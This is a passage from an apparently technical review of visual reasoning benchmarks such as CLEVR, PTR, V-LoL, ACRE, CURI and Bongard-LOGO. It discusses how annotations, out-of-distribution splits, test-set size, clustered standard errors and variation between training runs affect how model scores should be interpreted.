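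*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) checks for this by putting written questions into images and testing models on the original text, the image, and text the model first copied out of the image. If a model copies the text correctly and answers well from its copy but badly from the image, misreading cannot explain the gap. The models read the text well, and the paper concludes that their difficulty lay in reasoning from an image. The simple formula would have counted the whole gap between image and text as misreading.

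*MM-OPD* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a model's written reasoning sometimes contains the fact it needs but the model uses a different, distracting one. When the image was replaced with a caption or with the code that generates it, the same model chose better evidence and gave better answers. True annotations can therefore help even a model that had seen everything correctly, because a description makes the relevant facts easier to pick out.

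One test by Du and colleagues fits this explanation. They drew room maps from the true scene graphs and asked o3 for the direction of one object from another. The model scored 52.8% when the map showed every object in the graph and 91.3% when it showed only the objects relevant to the question. Both maps were accurate, so false information cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may still come from perception, since a crowded map is harder to read.

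### Why scores with different annotations are not comparable

Models that learn from different annotations are harder to rank by a single score. On the same PTR test questions, NS-VQA scores 62.1% and MAC scores 57.5%. But NS-VQA learned from masks, attributes and programs, while MAC learned only from answers, so the 4.6-point difference does not show which design is better. Hong and colleagues make the scores easier to interpret by listing, below each one, the annotations that the model learned from.

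It also matters when a model receives the annotations. MAC(P) and NS-VQA used annotations during training but not on the test images, so their scores reflect how well they handle new images. NS-VQA's perfect scores on concept questions come from a test in which it received the true masks and attributes of the test images. Those scores are useful for diagnosis but do not belong in a ranking, because a new photograph would not come with that information.

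For models that are not trained on the dataset, the same kind of help can come through the prompt. Ogata and colleagues tested four levels of instruction, from only marking which images fit to listing every possible attribute. In their main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886, where guessing gives 0.5. Both models were told that exactly one shape, texture or pattern defines the concept. Even these models benefited substantially from knowing which categories to consider, so comparing their scores with those of a model that had to discover the categories would be unfair.

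## How test scenes differ from training scenes

Most datasets take their test scenes from the same source as their training scenes. CLEVR's test images are new, but the same program made them, with the same shapes and colours and the same range of three to ten objects. A good score on them shows that a model has learned more than its training images, but not how it would perform on scenes with twenty objects, which neither set contains.

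An out-of-distribution test deliberately uses scenes that fall outside the range or the usual proportions of the training scenes. One such difference is the number of objects, which Helff and colleagues' comparison covers in its fourth column, "Variable number of test objects". Other tests change the background, the combinations of features, the kinds of object or the rules.

### More objects than in training

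A dataset has a variable number of test objects if its user can put more objects, ideally far more, in the test scenes than in the training scenes. The number of test items doesn't matter. PTR's scenes vary in their number of objects, but it doesn't qualify because the range is three to six in both training and testing.

V-LoL has the only full tick in this column. CLEVR, ACRE, CURI and Kandinsky Patterns have ticks in brackets, which probably mean that a user could generate larger test scenes although the published dataset has none. That reading fits CLEVR, since Vedantam and colleagues changed the number of objects per scene to between two and five when they used CLEVR's renderer for CURI. Raising the number is harder than lowering it, because CLEVR's program discards a scene when it runs out of places to put the next object, whereas V-LoL only has to make the train longer.

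Users of V-LoL can set the length of its trains. Helff and colleagues trained models on trains of two to four cars and tested them on trains of seven. Almost all the models did worse on the long trains. Helff and colleagues conclude that the models had imitated the distribution of the training data without understanding the problem.

That conclusion is plausible, but the training data may also fit more than one rule. Under Theory X, one way for a train to be eastbound is to have a barrel somewhere behind a golden vase. In trains of at most four cars, "somewhere behind" and "at most three cars behind" describe the same trains. A model that learned the second version would classify short trains correctly but misclassify a seven-car train with a vase in the first car, a barrel in the sixth and no short, closed car. Both versions fit the training images equally well, though the first is simpler.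 The test can show whether a model learned a version of the rule that extends to larger scenes, but a failure doesn't show that the model reasons badly about scenes of the size it trained on.

Extra cars also have different effects under V-LoL's other rules. Under the rule that compares a car's position with its numbers of loads and axles, only the second or third car can qualify, so a model has to ignore cars four to seven. Under another rule, one way for a train to be eastbound is to have cars of at least three colours. If each car's colour were random, 77% of four-car trains and 98% of seven-car trains would meet this condition. V-LoL's generator makes half the trains westbound, so in a seven-car test it would have to fill that half with rare trains of one or two colours, and the test would change more than train length.

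### New backgrounds

V-LoL can place the same trains in front of four backgrounds: a plain base scene, a desert, a desert with sky, and a scene with fisheye distortion. Helff and colleagues trained three neural image classifiers on the base scene only, using Theory X, and tested each on 10,000 images from each of the other three. Two of the classifiers, ResNet and EfficientNet, are convolutional networks. The third is a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them using attention. All three had already learned general image features from a large collection of photographs. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

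| Model | Test background | 100 training images | 1,000 training images | 8,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Desert | 69.9 | 68.8 | 83.1 |
| | Desert with sky | 67.8 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| | Fisheye | 64.0 | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| | *Baseline* | 75.9 | 87.5 | 99.0 |
| EfficientNet | Desert | 52.1 | 52.7 | 60.9 |
| | Desert with sky | 54.2 | 50.7 | 55.9 |
| | Fisheye | 53.7 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
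| | *Baseline* | 72.1 | 90.0 | 99.6 |
| Vision Transformer | Desert | 60.3 | 72.9 | 89.7 |
| | Desert with sky | 62.4 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| | Fisheye | 59.9 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| | *Baseline* | 62.5 | 76.4 | 92.7 |

The baseline is the average score, across the three new backgrounds, of models trained and tested on the same background. It rules out the explanation that models scored lower because deserts and distorted scenes are harder in themselves. A ResNet trained on 8,000 desert images scored 99.3% on new desert images.

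All three models did worse on the unseen backgrounds, but only EfficientNet fell close to guessing. After 8,000 training images, EfficientNet kept 12% to 22% of its baseline advantage over guessing across the backgrounds. ResNet kept about two thirds of its advantage on the two desert backgrounds and 55% on the fisheye background. The Vision Transformer kept 93% on the desert, 70% on the desert with sky and 55% on the fisheye background. ResNet and the Vision Transformer were still right more than 73% of the time on every background.

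The results also varied a lot between runs. ResNet's desert score after 1,000 training images had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so small differences between backgrounds mean little at that training set size.

Ranking these models by ordinary test scores would have been misleading. On new images of the base scene, EfficientNet scored 99.9%, ResNet 99.6% and the Vision Transformer 97.2%. On the unseen desert scene, the order reversed, and the Vision Transformer scored nearly 29 points higher than EfficientNet.

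Because the trains and the rule stay the same, a drop in accuracy on this test cannot come from harder logic. It means that how a model processes the image depends on the background. The drop doesn't establish whether the model had learned Theory X, since a model that no longer recognises a roof in front of sand will misclassify trains even if it has the right rule. The models also saw no variation in background during training, so training on three backgrounds and testing on the fourth would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn to ignore the background.

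### New combinations of familiar features

A person who knows what "red" and "cube" mean can recognise a red cube without having seen one before. Johnson and colleagues tested whether models can do the same with two extra versions of CLEVR. In the first version, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the second, the cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both versions.

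The researchers trained each model on the first version and tested it on both. On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, their best model's accuracy fell from 85% on the first version to 51% on the second. The model was about equally accurate on the colour of spheres in both versions, so the second version was not harder in general.

After the swap, the model still read the colour correctly about half the time, so it had not simply memorised which colours go with which shape. If it had chosen only among a shape's usual colours, it would have got every one of these questions wrong. The shape probably misled it in many of the cases it did get wrong. Accuracy on questions about material fell less, from 90% to 81%. These models date from 2016, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the design is still good. It includes spheres, whose combinations did not change, as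 a comparison.

ACRE has a similar test with a different result. Zhang and colleagues divided its 30,000 problems into three equal parts, each with its own training and test problems. One part is ordinary, and in another the training and test problems share no combination of shape, material and colour, although each shape, material and colour appears in training. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two parts. The best method scored 66.3% on the ordinary part and 69.0% on the part with new combinations.

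One likely reason is that an ACRE object's colour doesn't predict whether it lights up the machine. A red metal cube may work in one problem and not in the next, so a model needs the cube's features only to recognise it from panel to panel. To answer CLEVR's colour questions, a model has to identify the colour itself.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may have developed some causal reasoning, because they did as well with new combinations as on the ordinary part of the test. This is weak evidence, because the seven purely neural networks scored between 33.0% and 43.6% on the ordinary part, and always answering that the machine lights up would score about 37%. A score close to that level has little room to fall when the test changes, so stable scores are informative only if the ordinary score is well above it, as it was for the best method.

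### Familiar scenes in new proportions

In the third part of ACRE, the machine lights up in three of the six example panels in the training problems and in four of the six in the test problems. The first three panels always show an object that lights the machine, an object that doesn't, and the two together, so two of these panels are lit. Of the last three panels, one is lit in training and two are lit in testing. The method for working out the answer stays the same.

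Zhang and colleagues report that every model except their two best neuro-symbolic methods did worse on this test than on the ordinary part. Most of the drops look small. A ResNet-based network fell from 42.0% to 37.7% overall, but its accuracy changed much more on two types of question. It fell from 42.3% to 9.6% on questions about objects that had been on a lit machine with others but had failed to light it alone, and rose from 48.4% to 85.1% on questions that require comparing panels to work out an object's effect. A network that had become more inclined to answer "lights up" would produce this pattern. Anyone using the test should therefore look at the scores for each type of question.

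V-LoL allows a larger change of this kind. Its trains can follow either of two distributions. One preserves the patterns in Michalski's original trains, while in the other the features of each car are almost independent. Helff and colleagues trained their three neural classifiers on the first and tested them on the second, again with Theory X. Accuracy fell close to chance, and it fell more for models trained on more images.

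The rules for car shapes in Michalski's original trains suggest why this happened. Long cars were always rectangular, and hexagonal or elliptical cars always had a roof, so these cars were always short and closed. V-LoL has five colours where the original had five shapes. If each colour replaces one shape, two of the colours occur only on short, closed cars in the first distribution. Any train with a short, closed car is eastbound, so a classifier could label many trains correctly from colour alone. In the second distribution, those two colours can appear on any car. The link between colour and direction would also explain the effect of training size, because it is easier to learn from more images.

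This kind of test can reveal that a model relies on the proportions in its training data, but not which regularity it used, because many proportions change at once. Editing one feature in a single image is better suited to identifying the regularity.

### New kinds of object

In PTR, Hong and colleagues trained models on scenes with only chairs, refrigerators and carts, then tested them on scenes that also included tables and beds. The test questions are about parts that several categories share. For example, a model may fail to find a door on a table if it has learned to recognise doors only as a feature of refrigerators. A question about a sleep area would be unfair because only beds have one, so a model could not have learned to recognise it from the other furniture.

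The reduced training set had about 15% as much data as the full one, which alone would lower scores. Hong and colleagues therefore also trained each model on a set of about the same size drawn from all five categories. The difference between a model's two scores estimates how much the missing categories lower its score, apart from the effect of having less data.

This control changed how Hong and colleagues judged LCGN, a neural network that represents the objects as a graph and passes information between them. LCGN got a respectable score on the unfamiliar furniture, but it scored much higher after training on the same amount of data from all five categories, so its good result came mainly from learning well from few examples. MAC(P) had the same weakness, although its input included part masks and attributes. NS-VQA generalised well, and MDETR did best among the purely neural models. They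 attribute both results to explicit part detection, since a detector that has learned chair legs can also find table legs.

The result applies only to new objects built from familiar parts, so it doesn't show how a model would handle a bicycle.

### New rules

In CURI, the model must work out a rule from examples, so Vedantam and colleagues could withhold rules as well as scenes from training. They generated 14,929 rules, such as "all objects have the same colour", from a small formal language. They divided the rules between training and testing in several ways, which they call splits.

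| Split | What only the test rules contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A number applied to a new property | "Three" with a particular shape |
| Boolean operations | A colour in the same rule as a new "and" or "or" | "Purple" with "and" |
| Intrinsic properties | A new pair of colour and material | "Red" with "metal" |
| Extrinsic properties | A new pair of colour and position | "Grey" with position 7 |
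| Complexity | More than ten symbols | Any long rule |
| Variable binding | A new colour or shape | "Yellow", or "cylinder" |

In the variable binding split, yellow objects still appear in the training images, but no training rule mentions yellow. A network may train on thousands of yellow objects without ever having to identify them as yellow.

There are two further splits for comparison. In one, the same rules occur in training and testing, with new images. In the other, the rules are divided at random between training and testing. Two rules with different wording can have the same meaning, such as "A is larger than B" and "B is smaller than A". Vedantam and colleagues identified such pairs by running every rule on 990,000 images. In the random split, they kept rules that gave the same result on every image together, either in training or in testing.

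These splits differ in difficulty, and a model's score alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the new rules. Vedantam and colleagues therefore calculate a compositionality gap, which does not depend on any particular model. They compare two ideal learners that see the scenes perfectly and weigh the evidence exactly. The strong learner knows the training and test rules, while the weak learner knows only the training rules.

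Given a set of labelled examples *D* and a new scene *u*, each learner calculates the probability of a label *y* by adding up over all the rules *h* that it knows:

*p*(*y* | *u*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *p*(*y* | *h*, *u*) *p*(*h* | *D*)

The first factor indicates whether rule *h* gives the scene that label, and the second is the rule's probability given the examples. Rules that contradict the examples have zero probability. Each remaining rule has a weight proportional to *e*<sup>−0.2*l*</sup>, where *l* is its length, because people find longer rules harder to learn.

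For example, suppose two rules fit all the examples, one with five symbols and one with ten. Their weights are *e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37 and *e*<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.14, so the short rule gets 73% of the total. If a new scene fits only the short rule, the strong learner gives it a 73% chance of belonging. If the short rule is one of the test rules, the weak learner lacks it, so it gives all the weight to the long rule and rejects the scene.

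The compositionality gap is the difference between their scores on the test rules:

gap = *M*(*p*<sub>strong</sub>) − *M*(*p*<sub>weak</sub>)

Here *M* is any measure of performance, such as accuracy or mean average precision. When the training and test rules are the same, the gap is zero. In mean average precision, the gap is 34.4 points in the counting split and 86.5 points in the split with new colours. In accuracy, the gaps are 14.2 and 34.0 points, so gaps are comparable only when they are calculated with the same measure.

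The gap also depends on the counterexamples, which are the scenes that do not fit the rule. Suppose the true rule is "all objects are blue" and the five fitting images also have fewer than four objects each. A scene with three objects that are not all blue is a hard counterexample, because it eliminates the rival rule "fewer than four objects". Vedantam and colleagues used hard counterexamples in their main tests. When they chose counterexamples at random instead, the gap shrank by 5.5 points on average, although the rules were divided in the same way.

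The two ideal learners make real models' scores easier to interpret. A model that beats the weak learner has probably gone beyond the rules it trained on, since the weak learner already makes the best use of those. Vedantam and colleagues' best network, which received written lists of the objects, generally scored above the weak learner and far below the strong one, but in the counting split it scored below both.

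A score below the weak learner's is harder to interpret, because a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to new rules. The same network reached a mean average precision of only 63.9% when tested on the rules it had trained on, 52.8% on longer rules and 15.3% on rules with new colours. The 11-point drop on longer rules is small compared with the 36 points it was already missing on familiar rules.

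The compositionality gap measures only how new the rules are. In V-LoL's tests with longer trains and different backgrounds, the rule stays the same. A learner that already knew the rule and saw the scenes perfectly would do just as well on these tests, so the gap would be zero, even though real models did much worse. Calculating the gap also requires a complete list of the possible rules and an exact record of every scene. CURI has both because programs generated its rules and scenes, but a dataset of photographs with questions written by people has neither.

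## How many test items there are and what differences they can show

The number of test items is separate from the number of objects in a test scene. Adding an eighth car to each of V-LoL's seven-car trains could make the test harder, while adding a thousand images would only make the score more precise. Precision matters when two models have similar scores, because a small test often can't show which one is better.

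### Test items in each dataset

| Dataset | Test items | What the items share |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 149,988 questions | About ten questions per image |
| PTR | About 100,000 questions | About ten questions per image |
| CURI | 20,000 episodes in each split | Some episodes use the same rule |
| RAVEN | 14,000 problems | Each problem has its own images |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 2,250 images | Three classes with 750 images each |
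| V-LoL | 2,000 images | One rule for all the images |
| BONGARD-LOGO | 1,800 problems, in sets of 600, 480, 400 and 320 | Two images to classify per problem |

Each episode in CURI is a complete task that ends with 25 new images to classify. With so few images, a strong model could classify them all correctly without having found the rule. Vedantam and colleagues therefore also have models rank 44,787 scenes in every episode, and calculate mean average precision from the rankings.

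A dataset's total size can overstate how many test items it has. BONGARD-LOGO has 12,000 problems, but 9,300 are for training and 900 for validation, and its smallest test set has under 3% of the total. ACRE's total of 30,000 also includes training problems.

Kandinsky Patterns have no standard test size because researchers generate their own figures. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* uses 2,000 test images for each of five patterns and 500 for a sixth. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* uses 1,000 for its own variant. Two scores reported on Kandinsky Patterns may therefore come from different tests of different sizes.

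### How precise one score is

A test set is a sample. PTR's generator could have produced other questions, and the same model would have scored slightly differently on them. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The range *p* ± 1.96 × SE is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy over all the questions they could have drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

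NS-VQA scored 62.1% on PTR. With 100,000 independent questions, its standard error would be √(0.621 × 0.379/100,000) = 0.0015, or 0.15 points, which gives a 95% interval of 62.1 ± 0.3. The same accuracy on V-LoL's 2,000 images would have an interval of ±2.1. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

Scores for one type of question are less precise than the overall score. The human score on PTR, 84.8%, comes from 2,500 questions and has an interval of ±1.4 points. PTR has 14 detailed question types, so if those questions were spread evenly, each type would have about 180, and people's 82.9% on counting parts would have an interval of ±5.5 points. The 12.5-point gap between counting objects and counting parts is large enough to be credible, but a five-point gap between two types would be too small.

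The formula applies only to answers marked entirely right or wrong. VQA gives partial marks, and for such scores Miller uses √(Var(*s*)/*n*), where Var(*s*) is the variance of the marks. He points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the right-or-wrong formula for partial marks, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### Questions that come in groups

PTR's questions are not independent, because about ten of them are about each image. If a model mistakes a cart for a table, it may get several questions about that image wrong. Ten answers about one image therefore usually provide less information than ten answers about ten images. A clustered standard error allows for this:

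SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*s*<sub>*i,c*</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>*j,c*</sub> − *s̄*) )

Here *s*<sub>*i,c*</sub> is the mark for question *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the average mark. The sum runs over every pair of questions in the same group. If the average is 0.6, two right answers about the same image add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the sum, two wrong answers add 0.36, and a right and a wrong answer subtract 0.24. If answers within a group tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

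If the ten answers about a PTR image were always all correct or all wrong, the test would have only 10,000 independent items, and NS-VQA's interval would be ±0.95 instead of ±0.3. The true interval is probably between these values, and calculating it requires the model's answer to each question.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic's models on three text benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
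|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. It made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, partly because each passage has only three or four questions. MGSM, like PTR, has ten questions per group. If PTR's answers were as closely related within groups as MGSM's, NS-VQA's interval would be about ±0.57.

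NS-VQA, which had extra training annotations, leads MDETR by 62.1% to 59.8%. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores is √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), so the lead is 2.3 ± 0.4 points if all the questions are independent and 2.3 ± 1.4 if each image counts only once. The lead is larger than the uncertainty in both cases. MDETR's 0.9-point lead over MAC(P) is clear only if the questions are close to independent. The 1.4-point gain that MAC got from information about parts is borderline if each image counts only once.

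A researcher must also decide what counts as a group. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn, not on whether clustering changes the result. Clustering is justified when the sample contains only some of the groups the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. In one of their simulations, the sample included randomly chosen members of all 100 groups in the population. The ordinary standard error of 0.004 was appropriate there, although the clustered one was 0.100.

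By this reasoning, PTR's scores should be clustered by image, since its 10,000 test images are a small sample of the scenes its generator could make. Its questions come from 58 templates. Someone who only wants to know how well a model answers these kinds of question need not cluster by template, but someone who wants to know how well it reasons about parts in general should treat the 58 as a sample. If NS-VQA got either all or none of the questions from each template right, its interval would be ±12.5 points. That is an extreme case, but it shows how much less certain the broader conclusion is.

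Other datasets have groups too. The four questions in an ACRE problem share their example panels. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) replaces ACRE's images with text but keeps the four questions together, so its scores also need clustering. CURI has only 14,929 rules, so some must appear in more than one of the 20,000 test episodes in a split. BONGARD-LOGO's 400-problem test set has 20 problems for each of 20 pairs of attributes, such as "convex" with "symmetric".

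### Comparing two models on the same items

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way and again with guidance about which objects mattered. Its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was 70.34% without the guidance and 70.77% with it. On 2,250 images, each score has an interval of about ±1.9 points, and the difference, calculated as before, is 0.43 ± 2.7. These scores don't establish that the guidance improved accuracy, though the paper describes it as a marginal improvement.

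That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different images. Both versions classified the same images, and some images are harder than others for almost any model. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by taking the difference between the two models' marks on each item. If *r* is the correlation between their marks, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub>)

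With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference between the two CLEVR-Hans3 scores shrinks from ±2.7 to ±1.9, which is still far larger than the difference itself.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the difference between two models' scores depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A difference of 0.43 points is about ten images out of 2,250. If one model alone were right on 55 images and the other alone on 45, the difference would be ten images, with an interval of about ±20. For a ten-image difference, the interval would exclude zero only if there were no more than about 26 such images, split 18 to 8 for example. Each model got more than 650 images wrong, so they would have to get almost all the same images wrong.

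A researcher can use the same reasoning to choose a test before running it. The smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the differences in marks and *n* is the number of items. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If two models are each about 70% accurate and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, *v* is 0.21.

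| Independent items | Example | Smallest difference likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | BONGARD-LOGO's smallest test set, counting each problem once | 7.2 points |
| 2,000 | V-LoL | 2.9 |
| 2,250 | CLEVR-Hans3 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | PTR, counting each image once | 1.3 |
| 14,000 | RAVEN | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | PTR, if all questions were independent | 0.4 |

On BONGARD-LOGO's smallest test set, the best two models in Nie and colleagues' main comparison scored 65.4% and 64.7%, but the set is much too small to rank them.

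Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example with a three-point difference. His example assumes that each question is scored by the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which varies less than a score of 0 or 1. Under the assumptions in the table, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,800 questions.

### Variation between training runs

A trained model's score also depends on chance events in training, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Stammer and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the standard deviation of its scores, which was 0.30 and 0.37 points for the two image classifiers. All five runs used the same 2,250 test images, so the 0.30 in 70.34 ± 0.30 indicates how much the score would change after another training run, not how much it would change on other images.

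The spread between runs can also be the larger source of error. The neuro-symbolic model in the same experiments scored 81.71%, with a standard deviation of 3.09 points between runs, almost four times the standard error from the number of images. Averaging more runs would therefore reduce the error much more than adding test images. The standard error of an average over five runs is 3.09/√5, or about 1.4 points.

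Correcting the model with the full class rules raised its score by 9.6 points to 91.31 ± 3.13. That gain is nearly five times its standard error, so it is reliable. A simpler correction, telling the model that the colour grey never matters, raised the overall score by 1.6 points to 83.26 ± 6.46. That gain is only half its standard error, so the correction may not have improved overall accuracy.

Results on large tests can also vary widely between training runs. Vedantam and colleagues used 20,000 test episodes in each split, but the mean average precision of one network on the counting split still had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three training runs. In a V-LoL test that swapped the loads of two cars, EfficientNet's accuracy after the swap was 45.9 ± 24.1. The average describes the model poorly, since some training runs probably produced a classifier that handled the swap much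 better than others.

Hong and colleagues report one score for each model on PTR, without a spread. NS-VQA's 2.3-point lead over MDETR is too large to be explained by which questions were sampled, but it could still depend on the training run. If each model's scores varied between runs as much as the neuro-symbolic model's did on CLEVR-Hans3, a 2.3-point lead between single runs would be weak evidence that NS-VQA is better.

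Models that are only prompted with a dataset, not trained on it, may still answer differently from one attempt to the next. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the marks. In his example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can cut it by two thirds at most, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

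### What a generator changes

When a dataset has a generator, researchers can choose how many test items to make. Detecting a one-point difference on V-LoL would take about 16,500 test images under the assumptions above. One graphics card could render them in about 18 hours at four seconds per image, the time CLEVR's renderer needs. For a test that uses human-written questions about photographs, people would have to write thousands more questions.

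Generating more items makes a score more precise only for the kind of item the generator produces. All test images for Theory X concern the same rule, whether there are 2,000, as now, or 200,000. In Helff and colleagues' tests, a neuro-symbolic program called αILP was the best model on Theory X. More Theory X images would not have revealed that its accuracy fell sharply on V-LoL's numerical rule and most complex rule.

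BONGARD-LOGO's smallest test set has a similar limit. It is meant to test whether models can discover new abstract attributes, but all 320 problems involve the same one, having eight straight lines. Nie and colleagues chose it because the training set already contains similar attributes with other numbers of lines. Another thousand problems about eight lines would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not show how a model handles a less familiar attribute. Ten problems for each of 32 new attributes would test discovery better with the same number of problems.

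Questions with different wording can still test the same reasoning. CLEVR's test set has 140,352 unique questions, but they all come from the 90 question families that Johnson and colleagues wrote. A question about small red spheres and one about large blue cubes can require the same chain of reasoning steps.

The mix of questions also affects which model comes first. PTR's generator balances its question types, so the overall score depends on proportions that Hong and colleagues chose. NS-VQA scored higher overall, but MDETR scored higher on five of the 14 types, including stability, where it led by 58.0% to 41.2%. A test with a large enough share of stability questions would put MDETR first, even if NS-VQA still led on a much larger test with the present mix.

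## What reasoning the answer requires: relations, arithmetic, analogy and rules

The mix of question types can decide which model comes first on a dataset, so anyone comparing scores needs to know what reasoning the questions require. The last five columns of Helff and colleagues' comparison cover this: "Programmable logic", "Relation", "Arithmetic", "Analogy" and "ILP". A more basic check is whether the model is given a question or has to discover a rule.

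### Stated questions and inferred rules

In a stated-question task, the model receives an image and a question in words. In an inferred-rule task, it receives examples and must find the rule behind them before applying it to anything new.

| Dataset | What the model works from | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, PTR | An image and a question | The answer |
| ACRE | Six panels showing when a machine lights up | Which objects light it |
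| RAVEN | An incomplete set of panels and several candidates | How the panels change |
| Bongard-LOGO | Six images that fit a concept and six that do not | The concept |
| CURI | Five images that fit a concept and twenty that do not | The concept |
| Kandinsky Patterns | Figures inside and outside a pattern | The statement that defines the pattern |
| V-LoL | Typically 1,000 trains labelled eastbound or westbound | The rule behind the labels |

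On datasets that require inferring a rule, such as Bongard-LOGO, a model can also fail by choosing the wrong rule, even if it reads every image correctly and applies its rule perfectly. Nie and colleagues point out that an equilateral triangle may illustrate either "equilateral triangle" or "convex", and only the other images show which. A model that infers "triangle" when the concept is "convex" will reject a convex pentagon.

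The same images can be used to test whether a model can apply a rule and whether it can find one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, did both with Bongard's original puzzles. In the first test, the model received the rule and five labelled pairs of images, and had to classify the remaining pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of the images correctly and GPT-4o 77.5%. In the second, the model saw all twelve images and had to state the rule itself. Claude found the rule in 44 of 99 puzzles and GPT-4o in 24. The two scores are on different scales, since guessing gives 50% on the first test and almost nothing on the second, but the models performed similarly when given the rule and very differently when they had to find it.

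The number of examples also matters. All the images in one V-LoL experiment follow the same rule, so a neural network can learn it gradually over 1,000 images, much as it would learn to tell cats from dogs. In Bongard-LOGO and CURI, every problem has its own concept, and the model has only 12 or 25 images, respectively, to find it.

ACRE falls between the two kinds of task. The machine always works in the same way, lighting up if at least one object on it has a hidden power, and the model has to infer which objects have that power. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, a library of generated reasoning tasks, include a version of ACRE in text. One of its problems gives these results:

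1. Yellow rubber cylinder: on.
2. Red rubber sphere: off.
3. Both of these together: on.
4. Yellow metal sphere, red metal cylinder, brown rubber cylinder, purple rubber sphere and yellow rubber cube: on.
5. Brown rubber cylinder, purple rubber sphere and yellow rubber cube: off.
6. Yellow metal sphere and red metal cylinder: on.

The yellow rubber cylinder lights the machine, because it did so on its own. The brown rubber cylinder doesn't, because the machine stayed dark with it in the fifth trial. The machine lit up both times the yellow metal sphere was on it, but the red metal cylinder was there too, so either could be responsible. The right answer for the sphere alone is therefore "undetermined".

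A model that only tracks which objects appear on lit machines will get that last question wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this strategy covariation and designed ACRE so that the strategy fails on some questions. They took the idea from experiments in which young children worked out which objects activate a toy detector.

### When several rules fit the examples

CURI's examples can leave the rule undetermined too, but its models cannot answer "undetermined". In one case from Vedantam and colleagues, the example scenes fit three rules: "all objects are blue and have the same size", "there are fewer than four objects" and "all objects have the same colour". A new scene with one large and one small red cube fits the second and third rules but not the first, so the examples do not determine whether it belongs.

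Such coincidences are common when there are many possible rules. CURI's scenes have two to five objects. If those four numbers were equally common, five scenes chosen for an unrelated rule would all have fewer than four objects about one time in 32. Any one wrong rule is unlikely to fit all five positive examples, but CURI has 14,929 rules, so at least one wrong rule usually will. The twenty counterexamples eliminate many wrong rules but, as Vedantam and colleagues point out, even an ideal learner cannot be certain which rule is right. It will sometimes misclassify a new scene, so a score below 100% on CURI doesn't always mean that a model reasoned badly.

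Vedantam and colleagues contrast this with Raven-style matrices, the format RAVEN uses. Once a solver has worked out how the panels change, no uncertainty remains about which image completes the set. The solver also needs to find only one matching image, whereas a CURI concept has to apply to many scenes.

### Theory X as a program

Programmable logic means that the user of a generator can write the rule that labels the images. In V-LoL, the user writes it in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and logical rules. The Prolog program for Theory X calls a train eastbound if any of these conditions holds:

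1. The first car is short and closed.
2. The first car carries a golden vase, and some car behind it carries a barrel.
3. The train that remains after removing the first car is eastbound.

The third condition makes the program check the train one car at a time. Suppose a train has four long cars. The first is empty, and the others carry a golden vase, a diamond and a barrel, in that order. The first car is not short and has no vase, so the program removes it. The next car has a vase, and a barrel comes later, so the train is eastbound. If the vase and barrel were swapped, the program would run out of cars without meeting either of the first two conditions. It could not prove that the train is eastbound, so V-LoL would label it westbound.

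Changing "barrel" to "diamond" in the V-LoL program that sorts scenes into classes creates a new task with the same kind of images. Users can also add their own terms to the ones V-LoL supplies. CLEVR's question programs instead compute the answer to a question about a scene.

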